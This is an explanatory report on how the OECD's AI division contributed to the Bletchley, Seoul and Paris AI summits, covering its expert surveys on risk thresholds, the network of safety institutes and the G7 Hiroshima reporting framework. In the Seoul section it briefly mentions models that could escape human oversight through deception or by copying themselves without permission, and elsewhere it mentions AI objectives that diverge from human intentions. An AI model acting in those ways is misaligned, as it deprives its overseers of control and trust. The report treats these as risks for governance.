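# The OECD's AI division and the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

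## The OECD's AI division and the Bletchley summit of 2023

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body in Paris through which 38 member countries compare their policies and agree on common standards. Its artificial intelligence (AI) division runs the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a public website of AI data and policies. Governments held three international AI summits between November 2023 and February 2025. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park, South Korea and the UK hosted the second in Seoul, and France hosted the third in Paris. In a December 2024 speech, the OECD (2024) described its role as "providing analysis in support of the AI Summits". The next summit took place in India in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026) summarises the speech that Cormann,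 the OECD's Secretary-General, gave there.

### What the OECD can do about AI

In March 2024 the OECD (2024) sent comments to a United Nations advisory body, which had listed fifteen functions that the international governance of AI might require. The OECD responded to each function, and its answers give a fair picture of its powers. It called itself primarily "a forum for expert analysis and sharing of best practice". For the regular review of national AI policies, it cited a database that its staff have kept since 2018, now jointly with the European Commission. The database then held over 1,000 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. National contact points update their countries' entries through a survey every six months.

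The OECD's replies on other functions were less substantial. The UN body wanted someone to rate existing and upcoming AI models for risk. The OECD pointed to its framework for classifying AI systems and its reports on risk management, but did not offer to rate or test any model. On enforcement, it cited contact points in 50 countries that handle complaints against multinational companies outside the courts. The binding AI laws it mentioned, the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention, belong to other bodies.

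The OECD's answer on enforcement also included its AI Incidents Monitor, which uses news reports to track harms from AI systems and hazards that could lead to harm. In its December 2024 speech, the OECD reported that incidents and hazards involving generative AI had increased 53-fold since late 2022. Because the Monitor depends on coverage by reputable news outlets, growing press interest may account for part of that rise.

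The OECD's best-known instrument in this field is a set of ten AI Principles, which its members and several other countries adopted in 2019 as a non-binding Recommendation. *AI Governance and the Role of the OECD* (Sheehan and Perset, 2024), written by two OECD officials, sorts the ten into two groups. Five call for AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights and fairness, is transparent and explainable, is robust, secure and safe, and has someone accountable for it. The other five cover areas for government action, from research funding and computing infrastructure to regulation, skills and international cooperation. The principles matter because others have built on them, beginning with the G20, which based its own AI principles on the OECD's.

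### Where the division sits

The OECD's member governments make its decisions in a Council and the committees beneath it, and a permanent Secretariat under the Secretary-General does the daily work. For AI, government delegates meet in a Working Party on AI Governance (OECD, 2023). The working party directs the Observatory, whose staff belong to the Secretariat's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation. Jerry Sheehan headed the directorate in 2024.

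Karine Perset ran the Observatory through all three summits. At the time of Bletchley the OECD had no separate AI division, and Perset led an AI Unit inside the directorate's Digital Economy Policy Division. A Division on AI and Emerging Digital Technologies followed in 2024, with Perset as acting head. She still held that title in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Karine Perset* (2025), a contributor's page on a Singapore government site. She is now deputy head. The OECD's *Sara Rendtorff-Smith* page lists Rendtorff-Smith, previously an adviser at Denmark's mission to the United Nations, as head since January 2026. According to the OECD's *Karine Perset* page, Perset's remit covers the Observatory, a forum on emerging technologies and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

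GPAI began as a separate grouping of governments and experts, though the OECD hosted its secretariat. The two attended the Bletchley summit in November 2023 as separate organisations. In July 2024 they announced an "Integrated Partnership", which had 44 countries by the end of that year. Its plans included a toolkit to help governments apply the AI Principles and a common format for reporting AI incidents, neither of which existed at the time of the summit.

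Material that carries the OECD's name comes from several sources, which affects how it should be read. Governments adopted the AI Principles, and OECD staff produce the policy database. Much of the research on AI and jobs comes from another directorate, for employment, labour and social affairs. The opinions in an expert group's minutes are those of the experts, who advise the OECD informally and cannot commit its members to anything.

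### Bletchley, 1–2 November 2023

The British hosts limited their summit to "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that British officials explained this choice by pointing to existing forums. They mentioned the OECD's Principles, GPAI and the G7's talks on AI, some of which dealt mainly with other questions. On that account, the hosts held the summit partly because they saw a gap in the work of bodies like the OECD.

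In its summary of the summit preparations, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK Government said it had "engaged extensively" with companies, countries and multilateral organisations, and gave the OECD as its first example of a multilateral organisation. It did not say what the OECD had contributed. The UK Government's attendance list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes seven multilateral organisations: the OECD, the Council of Europe, the European Commission, GPAI, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the United Nations.

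The list gives the names of organisations but not of their delegates. No OECD official appears as a chair or speaker in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries of the eight roundtables on the first day. The summaries for the second day mention GPAI and "multilateral organisations" but not the OECD. These documents show that the OECD attended, but not who, if anyone, spoke for it.

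The host's closing account, the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), is more forthcoming. The OECD comes up in four places:

- Digital ministers noted that a planned scientific report on frontier AI could complement the work of the UN's advisory body, GPAI and the OECD.
- Participants discussed the OECD's contributions, "including its AI Futures expert group and the OECD AI Policy Observatory", and welcomed them as a help in building "a robust evidence base".
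- The UK "and other parties" saw a "vital role" for the OECD and GPAI as sources of evidence and policy advice, so that national approaches to AI fit together better.
- Several countries welcomed the coming review of the 2019 AI Principles.

This praise carries limited weight. The UK wrote the Summary as chair, and no other government put its name to the wording. Only the second passage is about participants in general; "the UK and other parties" could mean a handful. UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the G7 received similar compliments. The summit also gave the OECD no tasks. Britain's science ministry commissioned the scientific report, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Governments and the companies themselves took responsibility for testing new models before release, partly through new AI safety institutes, the first of which the UK announced.

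*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 states and the European Union supported, does not mention the OECD. It refers four times to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" without specifying which fora. Twelve of the 28 states, including China, India and Brazil, are not OECD members, which may have made neutral wording attractive. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Declaration does not single out the United Nations as a forum either, and mentions it only in reference to the Sustainable Development Goals.

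The OECD also had a less formal connection to the summit, through people who took part in both. Bengio had attended the first meeting of the OECD's AI Futures group in July 2023, as had two British officials, one of them head of international work at the government's Office for AI. Two of the eight chairs on the summit's first day had also attended that meeting: Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, who led the session on the international community, and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, who led the one on national policy. The Partnership on AI afterwards welcomed the "commitment to multilateral processes, such as the G7 and the OECD". All of them came to Bletchley for their own institutions. The overlap shows that the OECD had already gathered some of the same experts to discuss a similar subject, but it does not show that the OECD influenced the summit's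 outcome.

### The definition of an AI system

In the same month, the OECD's Council adopted an updated definition of an AI system. This was unrelated to the summit and has arguably had a wider reach than the Chair's praise. The definition, which Sheehan and Perset reproduce, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives", how to generate outputs. It does this for "explicit or implicit objectives", so nobody needs to have written the goal down. The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, provided they can influence a physical or virtual environment. The definition adds that systems differ in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

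The definition covers far more than the Bletchley governments had been discussing. It applies to AI systems regardless of capability, from programs that recommend films to the largest language models. Lawmakers need that breadth because they must settle what a statute on AI applies to before they can treat some systems more strictly than others. The OECD told the UN body in 2024 that legislators in several jurisdictions were drawing on the definition. As a Council decision, it carries the authority of the member governments, which reports by the division or its experts do not.

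### The AI Futures group

The expert group that participants welcomed at Bletchley was then less than four months old. The Observatory ran it jointly with the Strategic Foresight Unit in the Secretary-General's office. Its co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. Its mandate was to help governments prepare for developments that other OECD groups, which focused on present-day AI, did not cover. These included the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the founding note describes as AI that could exceed human-level intelligence across a broad range of activities.

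According to the OECD's summary of the first meeting, on 13 July 2023, the group had 54 members from at least 21 countries. They came from companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepMind, and from universities, governments and campaign groups. Members disagreed early on about openly released models. Some saw them as a check on a few firms' control of the technology, while others worried about misuse and accidents. Members also disagreed about whether AGI was likely and how much attention it deserved compared with the harms of narrower systems. They decided to report such differences rather than force a consensus.

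The group's main instrument was a survey, which the OECD (2024) described in its account of the second meeting, in September 2023. Staff and members compiled 131 items: 43 possible risks, 21 benefits and 67 policy solutions. Each expert scored every item from 0 to 10 for importance, which combined the size of an effect with its probability, and again for "actionability", meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if they had the political will. An actionability score of 10 meant near certainty that those countries could solve the problem by themselves. Staff also measured how widely the answers to each item varied.

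Staff used the two scores to sort the items into four groups. Important and actionable items were labelled "policy opportunities", while important items over which governments seemed to have little influence were labelled as needing "heightened attention". The other two groups held items of lower importance. Staff then built scenarios from the items that ranked in the top fifth for importance and the top half for actionability. In the good scenarios, developers trained and released high-risk models under controls and countries cooperated on safety. In the bad ones, international competition set off a race to the bottom.

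That filter excluded from the scenarios any danger that the experts thought grave but nearly impossible to act on, however high its importance score. Members saw part of the problem and asked the staff to make clear that low actionability did not mean low priority. Some also suspected that familiar topics, such as AI safety, scored well because they were familiar. The survey records what one well-informed group believed in 2023, and its scores are not measured probabilities.

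The governments at Bletchley were praising a line of work that had not yet produced findings. The group had met twice by then. Its survey results were still provisional, and staff had left them out of the meeting summary because late answers were changing them. The exercise that would use the scenarios was planned for 9 November, a week after the summit closed.

The group's findings took another year to appear. By June 2024, as the OECD recorded after the fifth meeting, the group had grown to more than 65 members and had settled on a list of 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options. A draft report cut each category to ten. The staff planned to incorporate the experts' comments and then send the draft to the working party of government delegates for review. The OECD published the report on 14 November 2024 as *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy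 imperatives*.

The benefits include faster scientific progress, higher productivity, less poverty, better health care and education, and better forecasting. The economic case was uncertain. Estimates in the OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a summary for general readers, ranged from a 1 to 7% rise in world output by 2033 to a speculative tenfold increase over decades if AGI arrived.

Several of the ten risks would have fit the Bletchley agenda, including more sophisticated cyberattacks, races in which companies or countries put speed before safety, and AI systems whose objectives diverge from human intentions, with "possible catastrophic consequences". Others belong to an older OECD agenda of inequality, privacy, opaque decisions and the concentration of power in a few firms and countries. Biotechnology, which the Bletchley Declaration had singled out together with cybersecurity, has no heading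 of its own.

The policy priorities are firm for a body without regulatory powers. They include clear rules on who is liable when AI causes harm, bans on some uses ("red lines"), compulsory disclosure of how developers built and tested high-risk systems, risk management throughout a system's life, and public money for safety research. The paper also says governments should work together on safety standards to reduce competitive pressure in AI development. The proposals do not bind any government, and a disclaimer under the OECD's online summary states that opinions there are not necessarily the official views of the organisation or its members.

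At that June meeting the experts also discussed plans for their second year. Some wanted a dedicated stream of work on AGI, while others thought the subject already got too much attention. Several proposed a study of risk thresholds, the levels of computing power or danger above which developers would need to take extra precautions. Participants agreed that the group should avoid duplicating others' work, and warned that this would become harder as more countries set up AI safety institutes.

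## Risk thresholds and safety institutes around the Seoul summit of 2024

The UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists three multilateral organisations as participants in the second summit, held on 21 and 22 May 2024: the European Commission, the OECD and the United Nations. The Bletchley list had seven. The OECD also joined the leaders' session, held by video link on the first day. Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* names Secretary-General Mathias Cormann among the participants, and the Prime Minister of Canada reported that the OECD was present. Neither account includes any remarks by Cormann.

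At that session ten countries and the European Union endorsed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024). Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, it mentions the OECD. The leaders wanted to strengthen cooperation on AI through the OECD, the UN, the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe and GPAI, and they welcomed "the recently updated OECD AI principles". All of the ten countries except Singapore belong to the OECD, so the wording was probably easy to agree on. The next day, ministers from a wider group of 27 countries, ten of them outside the OECD, met with the EU. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) does not mention the OECD.

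The update the leaders welcomed was less than three weeks old. On 2 May, the OECD's annual ministerial meeting had held a 20-minute session called *Towards Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI* (OECD, 2024).

The ministers at Seoul planned to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Their examples of severe risk were models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. They intended to work with companies, civil society and academics, and gave the OECD no part in the task.

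In July 2024, OECD staff and the co-chairs of the AI Futures group opened the *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, citing the Seoul texts as a reason. They wrote that 27 countries and 16 companies had "committed to setting risk thresholds", which is stronger than what the ministers had agreed to. They were more careful about the thresholds themselves, noting complaints that existing ones were somewhat arbitrary and that nobody could enforce the companies' voluntary commitments.

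### Four kinds of threshold

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, distinguish four main kinds of threshold. Take an imaginary model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon:

- A training compute threshold depends on the number of calculations used to train the model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations. Crossing it reveals nothing about weapons, but it can mark the model for closer examination.
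- A capability threshold depends on what the model can do and what safeguards surround it. If tests show that the model gives amateurs real help, the developer needs tighter security or restricted access before release.
- A red line is a capability that no safeguard makes acceptable. If the model could guide an amateur through the whole process, say, the developer would have to stop work on it or withdraw it.
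- A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of the harm itself, for instance the yearly chance that the model contributes to an attack with more than a thousand deaths.

Other industries already use risk thresholds. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators can check such a figure against decades of flights and component tests, but no comparable record exists for frontier models.

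OpenAI has used "risk thresholds" for what others call capability thresholds, and the OECD's consultation used the phrase for every kind of threshold. Some of the disagreement in the answers to it may therefore be about terminology.

### What the experts agreed on

Three of the study's six authors worked at OECD.AI, including Karine Perset. The others came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, and Oxford University. The study is therefore research by OECD staff and outside academics, and does not represent the position of the member governments.

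The authors invited 379 experts to take the survey in September and October 2024. Of these, 268 belonged to the OECD's own expert network and 111 were AI researchers outside it. The 166 who took part rated up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). All the questions were optional, and the number of answers per statement fell from about 160 at the start to about 113 at the end. A selection of the average scores shows where opinion was firm and where it was not:

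| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay under a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Training compute alone should not decide whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
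| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The highest scores went to statements that few people would dispute, such as that outsiders should be able to check a threshold. Agreement was weaker for statements that implied a definite consequence for a company, and the average score for an automatic bar to deployment was exactly neutral.

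Training compute divided the experts more than any other subject. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using it to select models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents were in favour (0.79). Only about a fifth of those who gave their sector worked in business, so the size of that gap is uncertain. In the public consultation, 25 of the 45 participants called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted it used alongside other thresholds. Three thought compute thresholds sufficient by themselves, and four strongly opposed them.

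The argument over compute reflects a wider measurement problem. Training compute is fairly easy to count and verify, but it indicates little about danger, and more efficient training methods can make a fixed threshold obsolete. Capability is closer to what governments care about, but measuring it depends on model evaluations, whose limitations the experts regarded as a serious obstacle (1.21). They also agreed that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities (1.13). Risk matters most but is the hardest of the three to estimate. Governments choosing among these measures therefore have to trade relevance against reliability. Any threshold may also become less useful once it is adopted, because developers who know it can work to stay just below it.

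Respondents also supported input from intergovernmental organisations such as the OECD (1.19), slightly more than input from AI companies (1.12). They preferred that accredited third parties check whether a model had crossed a threshold (1.28), rather than state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). If a model crossed a capability threshold, they wanted its developer to tell an independent public body (1.16), for which the questionnaire gave an AI safety institute as an example. Private-sector respondents supported this duty noticeably less (0.5) than the rest did (1.33).

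### Doubts, and what followed

Schuett and colleagues did not directly ask survey respondents whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that the 98 statements about how to design thresholds may have implied that they were desirable. The question came up when the researchers presented early results to the AI Futures group on 14 November 2024. According to the OECD's summary, participants wanted more thought about when a threshold is the right tool. They suggested that a speed limit for cars makes sense because danger rises steeply beyond a certain speed, but that not every AI risk necessarily follows that pattern. Some experts distinguished the level of risk, which researchers can study, from the level a society will tolerate, which is a value judgement. Others pointed to the gap between what people can measure and what they would like to measure.

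The survey's averages don't resolve these objections, even where respondents agreed. For example, a high score for "enforceable" doesn't help a regulator who has no trustworthy number to enforce.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, OECD staff and the British safety institute convened a panel on risk thresholds. It brought together people from the nuclear and aviation industries and representatives of Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and others. Participants doubted that AI thresholds could use probabilities as precise as aviation's, because frontier models are new, change constantly and have many uses. Someone objected that nuclear power had also been new when its engineers began discussing thresholds. Participants also noted that developers' safety policies tended to cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and AI autonomy.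 They warned that this agreement might be groupthink.

The full study came out on 29 August 2025, six months after the Paris summit, for which the Seoul ministers had wanted proposals. It recommends no particular threshold. Schuett and colleagues offer it as evidence for later decisions and call for better models of how harm might occur, outside verification and a structured way of forming stakeholder panels. In November 2024, the AI Futures group had considered a project on red lines in high-risk industries, among other proposals for 2025, but settled on scenarios of how AI's capabilities and effects on particular sectors might develop.

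### The network of safety institutes

The other result of the Seoul summit that bears on the OECD's position is a short annex to the leaders' declaration, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The same ten countries and the EU agreed to link the public bodies that test AI models and study their safety. They expected this to include shared evaluations and data sets, exchanges of information about models, and monitoring of "AI harms and safety incidents". The OECD did not sign. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) pointed out that the signatories set no specific goals or mechanisms for the work.

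The International Network of AI Safety Institutes met for the first time in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. It had ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed at Seoul, while Germany and Italy had signed but did not become separate members. The members called themselves "technical organisations" in their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

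The institutes had already run a first joint test, which NIST (2024), the American standards agency, described in a fact sheet on the launch of their network. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages and a type of hallucination, or made-up output. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, so two institutes might test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed a risk threshold.

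The network has since narrowed its description of itself. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States had been its first chair. The members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, as they completed their first guidance on best practice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AISI, describes the guidance as help for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities, and which records evaluators should keep.

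The OECD is not on the network's membership lists of 2024, 2025 or 2026, and the accompanying announcements give it no other status. It is mentioned only in NIST's account of the first meeting, which describes the members' shared approach to risk assessment as building partly on "the progress made through the OECD". Outsiders had proposed closer ties. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggested that international organisations could be observers and give expert input to working groups. *Safer together*, an article by the non-profit The Future Society on the OECD's website, discussed three ways to run the network, one of which was a permanent secretariat inside an organisation such as the OECD or the UN.

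That arrangement would have given the institutes an established network of experts, legal protections and a fair way to share costs. The Future Society also saw drawbacks: slow procedures, less cooperation from companies, and a gradual shift away from frontier risks as the host tried to balance its members' interests. The governments kept the coordinating role themselves.

### Who does what

The OECD described its place among international bodies in its March 2024 submission to the UN's advisory body. The working party of government delegates prepared the text with the Secretariat and discussed it at two meetings, so it carries more weight than a staff blog post. The OECD credited the UN with "undisputed expertise" in helping countries build capacity, in AI for social benefit and in human rights law, and presented its own work as complementary. It offered the AI Futures group to scan for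 future risks, but added that any new effort should fit with the AI summits and the International AI Safety Report. It called these "credible options" for some of the functions the UN body had in mind.

The submission does not mention safety institutes, which were then few and new. It comes closest in a brief note that the UN body's model of governance seemed to lack "evaluation, verification and validation". Those are the institutes' main tasks, and the OECD did not claim them or propose who should perform them. The usual division of labour, in which institutes test models and the OECD compares policies, is an inference from what each does, since the OECD did not set it out in 2024.

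The inference is reasonable. The institutes examine particular models and develop methods for doing so. The OECD's instruments do not require access to unreleased models. It maintains definitions, a database of national policies and a monitor of incidents in the news. In its input to a UN dialogue on AI governance, the OECD (2026) presented two further instruments as practical ways to apply its Principles: the questionnaire on which companies report their risk management, and a catalogue of more than 1,000 tools for making AI safer or more trustworthy.

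Supporters of a link between the OECD and the safety institutes see their strengths as complementary. The Future Society argued that the OECD's policy frameworks and wide contacts would balance the institutes' technical focus, and suggested joint work on incidents, yearly risk assessments and the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD can also reach governments that have no institute, since its policy database covers several times as many jurisdictions as the institutes' network has members. Other bodies already use its material. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel cited the Observatory and the incidents monitor, among other resources, in its preliminary report, according to the OECD (2026). The joint panel in Paris also offers some direct evidence for the supporters' view, because the division and an institute worked on one problem there instead of holding separate events.

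The same tasks also suggest duplication. At Seoul, governments proposed that their institutes help to monitor incidents, although the OECD already had a monitor and was developing a common reporting format. Within about a year, ministers, companies, standards bodies and the OECD all took an interest in thresholds. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* described the institutes' network as part of a field where the OECD, the G7, GPAI and several UN bodies were already active. Officials and experts have limited time, and each new forum takes up some of it. In November 2024, members of the AI Futures group again raised the danger of duplication, this time concerning GPAI's many projects.

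There is little reason to worry that the OECD and the network of safety institutes will overlap on testing, because the OECD does not test models. Overlap was most likely on incidents, but incident monitoring was not among the four priorities that the network adopted in San Francisco, and the network's later work has concentrated on evaluation. Overlap is harder to rule out in guidance on tools, because the OECD's catalogue and the network's advice to evaluators could serve some of the same readers. However, the catalogue gathers methods from many sources, while the institutes recommend how to carry out a test.

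## The Paris summit of 2025 and company reporting on AI risks

France hosted the third summit in Paris, where the OECD is based, on 10 and 11 February 2025, and the OECD held a week of its own events around it. The OECD (2025) told journalists that Cormann would speak at a conference on safe and ethical AI on 6 and 7 February, alongside speakers including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Maria Ressa and Joseph Stiglitz. On 7 February, the OECD would launch a system for companies to report how they manage AI risks. Cormann would then attend the summit, joining a roundtable on trust on the first day and a plenary session with heads of state on the second.

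The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI ran the conference, which was held at the OECD's headquarters. According to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), the association closed the event with a ten-point call to action, which does not represent the OECD's positions.

Several parts of the OECD contributed to the rest of the programme. The education director joined a French ministry's panel on AI in schools, and the employment director presented a survey of more than 6,000 firms on software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. The panel on risk thresholds with the British safety institute and an afternoon on standards and risk management at OECD headquarters were closer to the division's own work. The OECD organised the afternoon with a UN human rights project, the AI Standards Hub and the non-profit SaferAI. The OECD's *Shaping the Future of AI Governance*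 (2025) describes these sessions as official side events of the summit.

In its December 2024 speech to GPAI in Belgrade, the OECD said it was supplying analysis to the summits but did not name any particular study. It separately mentioned a "monitoring mechanism" for the G7's code of conduct, as part of its support for the G7 and G20. This mechanism was the reporting system it later launched in Paris.

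### What the summit said about the OECD

The AI Action Summit's closing text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), mentions the OECD once before the list of signatories. It acknowledges the OECD's "works" in a list of existing initiatives that also covers the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. The statement gives the OECD no task and does not mention the new reporting system, although the list includes the G7 process from which that system came.

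Some of the summit's plans were close to OECD work. The signatories promised to "continue the work on AI transparency" without saying who would do it. They also wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, but again named no organisation. The OECD had presented new evidence on that subject days earlier. The signatories were more specific on energy, welcoming an observatory with the International Energy Agency.

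The OECD signed the Paris statement, though it had not signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. The United States and the United Kingdom, both OECD members, did not sign it, so the OECD's signature does not show that all its member governments agreed with the text.

### From the Hiroshima Code to a questionnaire

The reporting system began with the G7, which started its Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in May 2023. By the end of that year the process had produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions ask them to:

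1. assess and reduce risks throughout development, including before release;
2. find and deal with weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release;
3. publish what their systems can and cannot do;
4. share information and report incidents;
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk;
6. invest in security;
7. help users identify AI-generated content;
8. give priority to research on safety and on risks to society;
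9. apply AI to global problems such as climate change and health;
10. support international technical standards;
11. protect personal data and intellectual property.

The G7 had no way to check whether anyone followed the code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, it asked the OECD to develop one. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), which is on the British government's website, the OECD tested a draft questionnaire between 9 July and 6 September with 20 organisations from ten countries. The participants included developers of advanced models, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI systems. The OECD presented the results to the G7 on 18 September, then compared the draft with existing reporting schemes to avoid asking companies for the same information twice.

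The OECD launched the finished Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025 at an event it held with the French government, three days before the Paris summit opened. Cormann later placed the launch at the summit itself. The framework followed from a request by the G7. In its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), Business at OECD, which represents employers at the OECD, calls it a G7 framework that the OECD supported. In the OECD's press release for the launch (2025), Cormann said that comparable reporting would help in "ultimately building trust in AI systems".

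### What organisations have to answer

The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* ties each section to particular actions in the code:

| Section | Example of a question | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risk | How do you test whether a model is fit to leave development? | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
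| Managing risk and security | How do you limit access to the weights of unreleased models? | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| Transparency about systems | Do you publish clear reports on capabilities and limitations? | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Governance and incidents | Do you report information about incidents publicly? | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Marking AI content | Do you use labels or watermarks? | 7, 10 |
| Safety research | What research are you pursuing to reduce social or environmental risks? | 1, 7, 8 |
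| Human and global interests | Do you support education about AI? | 9 |

Most questions require a written answer, which can be any length. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the work takes three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation can gather the information. The OECD publishes the answers on its website under the organisation's name and invites a new report each year.

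The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025), by lawyers at the firm Covington, explained at the launch that OECD staff would confirm only that an organisation had answered every question and that its links worked. The OECD now goes further, stating in a disclaimer on its site that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publication. Participating organisations may appear under a common brand, but this does not mean that the OECD endorses their practices or certifies that they comply with the code. The system collects companies' own accounts of how they apply the code, although the OECD calls it a way to monitor the code's application.

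### One question and two answers

The first question is how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) described two schemes. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on severe risks, the company rates how capable a model is in several risk categories, using capability thresholds of the kind debated after Seoul. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one rated "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further.

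The second scheme covers the whole business. OpenAI sorts risks by type, such as security, legal compliance or reputation, and judges how likely each is and how badly it could affect users, the public and the company. It then compares the result with "defined risk thresholds" and classifies each risk as acceptable, in need of mitigation, or unacceptable. The answer ends by listing eight areas of concern, from help with biological attacks to privacy and bias.

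OpenAI's answer shows how the company classifies risks and at what points it would hold a model back. OpenAI does not give the value of any threshold, identify the person or committee who decides whether a model has crossed one, or provide the rating of any existing model. It also does not explain how it weighs damage to its own reputation against danger to the public, although its scheme covers both.

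Some of OpenAI's other answers are easier to check. It wrote that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had probed GPT-4o before launch. It named the American and British safety institutes among its outside assessors and linked to its published technical document on the model.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the first question with a single sentence that refers readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, and it handles most of the other questions the same way. The hub may contain more detail than OpenAI's answer, so this does not show that Anthropic discloses less. But readers cannot compare the two companies' definitions of risk using the OECD's site alone, and Anthropic can change the hub at any time while the report keeps its original date.

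### The first round

By the launch, six American and seven Japanese companies had pledged to report. Twelve of them did so by 23 April 2025, eight days after the first deadline, and Amazon followed in October. Several of the first 19 reports came from organisations that few people would associate with advanced AI, including a Korean preparatory school and a German advisory firm with fewer than ten employees.

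In September 2025, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, by Perset and Fialho Esposito, analysed the reports received by then, which covered 20 organisations. Perset's authorship makes the study the division's own work. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page now gives the number of reports analysed as 25, which is the total for all of 2025 and includes five reports that came out after the study.

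Most organisations used both measurements and expert judgement to evaluate risks, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the study. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Large technology companies paid more attention to society-wide risks and evaluated them with more advanced methods. Firms that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few used watermarks or similar technical markers, apart from some large companies.

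The OECD (2025) made a bolder claim in its press release than in the study, announcing that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The study relied on what those developers had written about themselves, so it can show which practices companies report, but not whether their systems have become safer.

### Comparable in principle

The OECD argues that the framework can be useful even if nobody checks every answer. If all companies respond to the same questions, they can learn from each other, customers and governments can compare their practices, and a company that operates in many countries can avoid writing a new report for each. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD director responsible for this work, said in September 2025 that common reference points could spread good practice and reduce the differences between national rules. *How the G7's new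 AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025), an OECD post from the time of the launch, said that the effect would depend on key companies reporting consistently over time.

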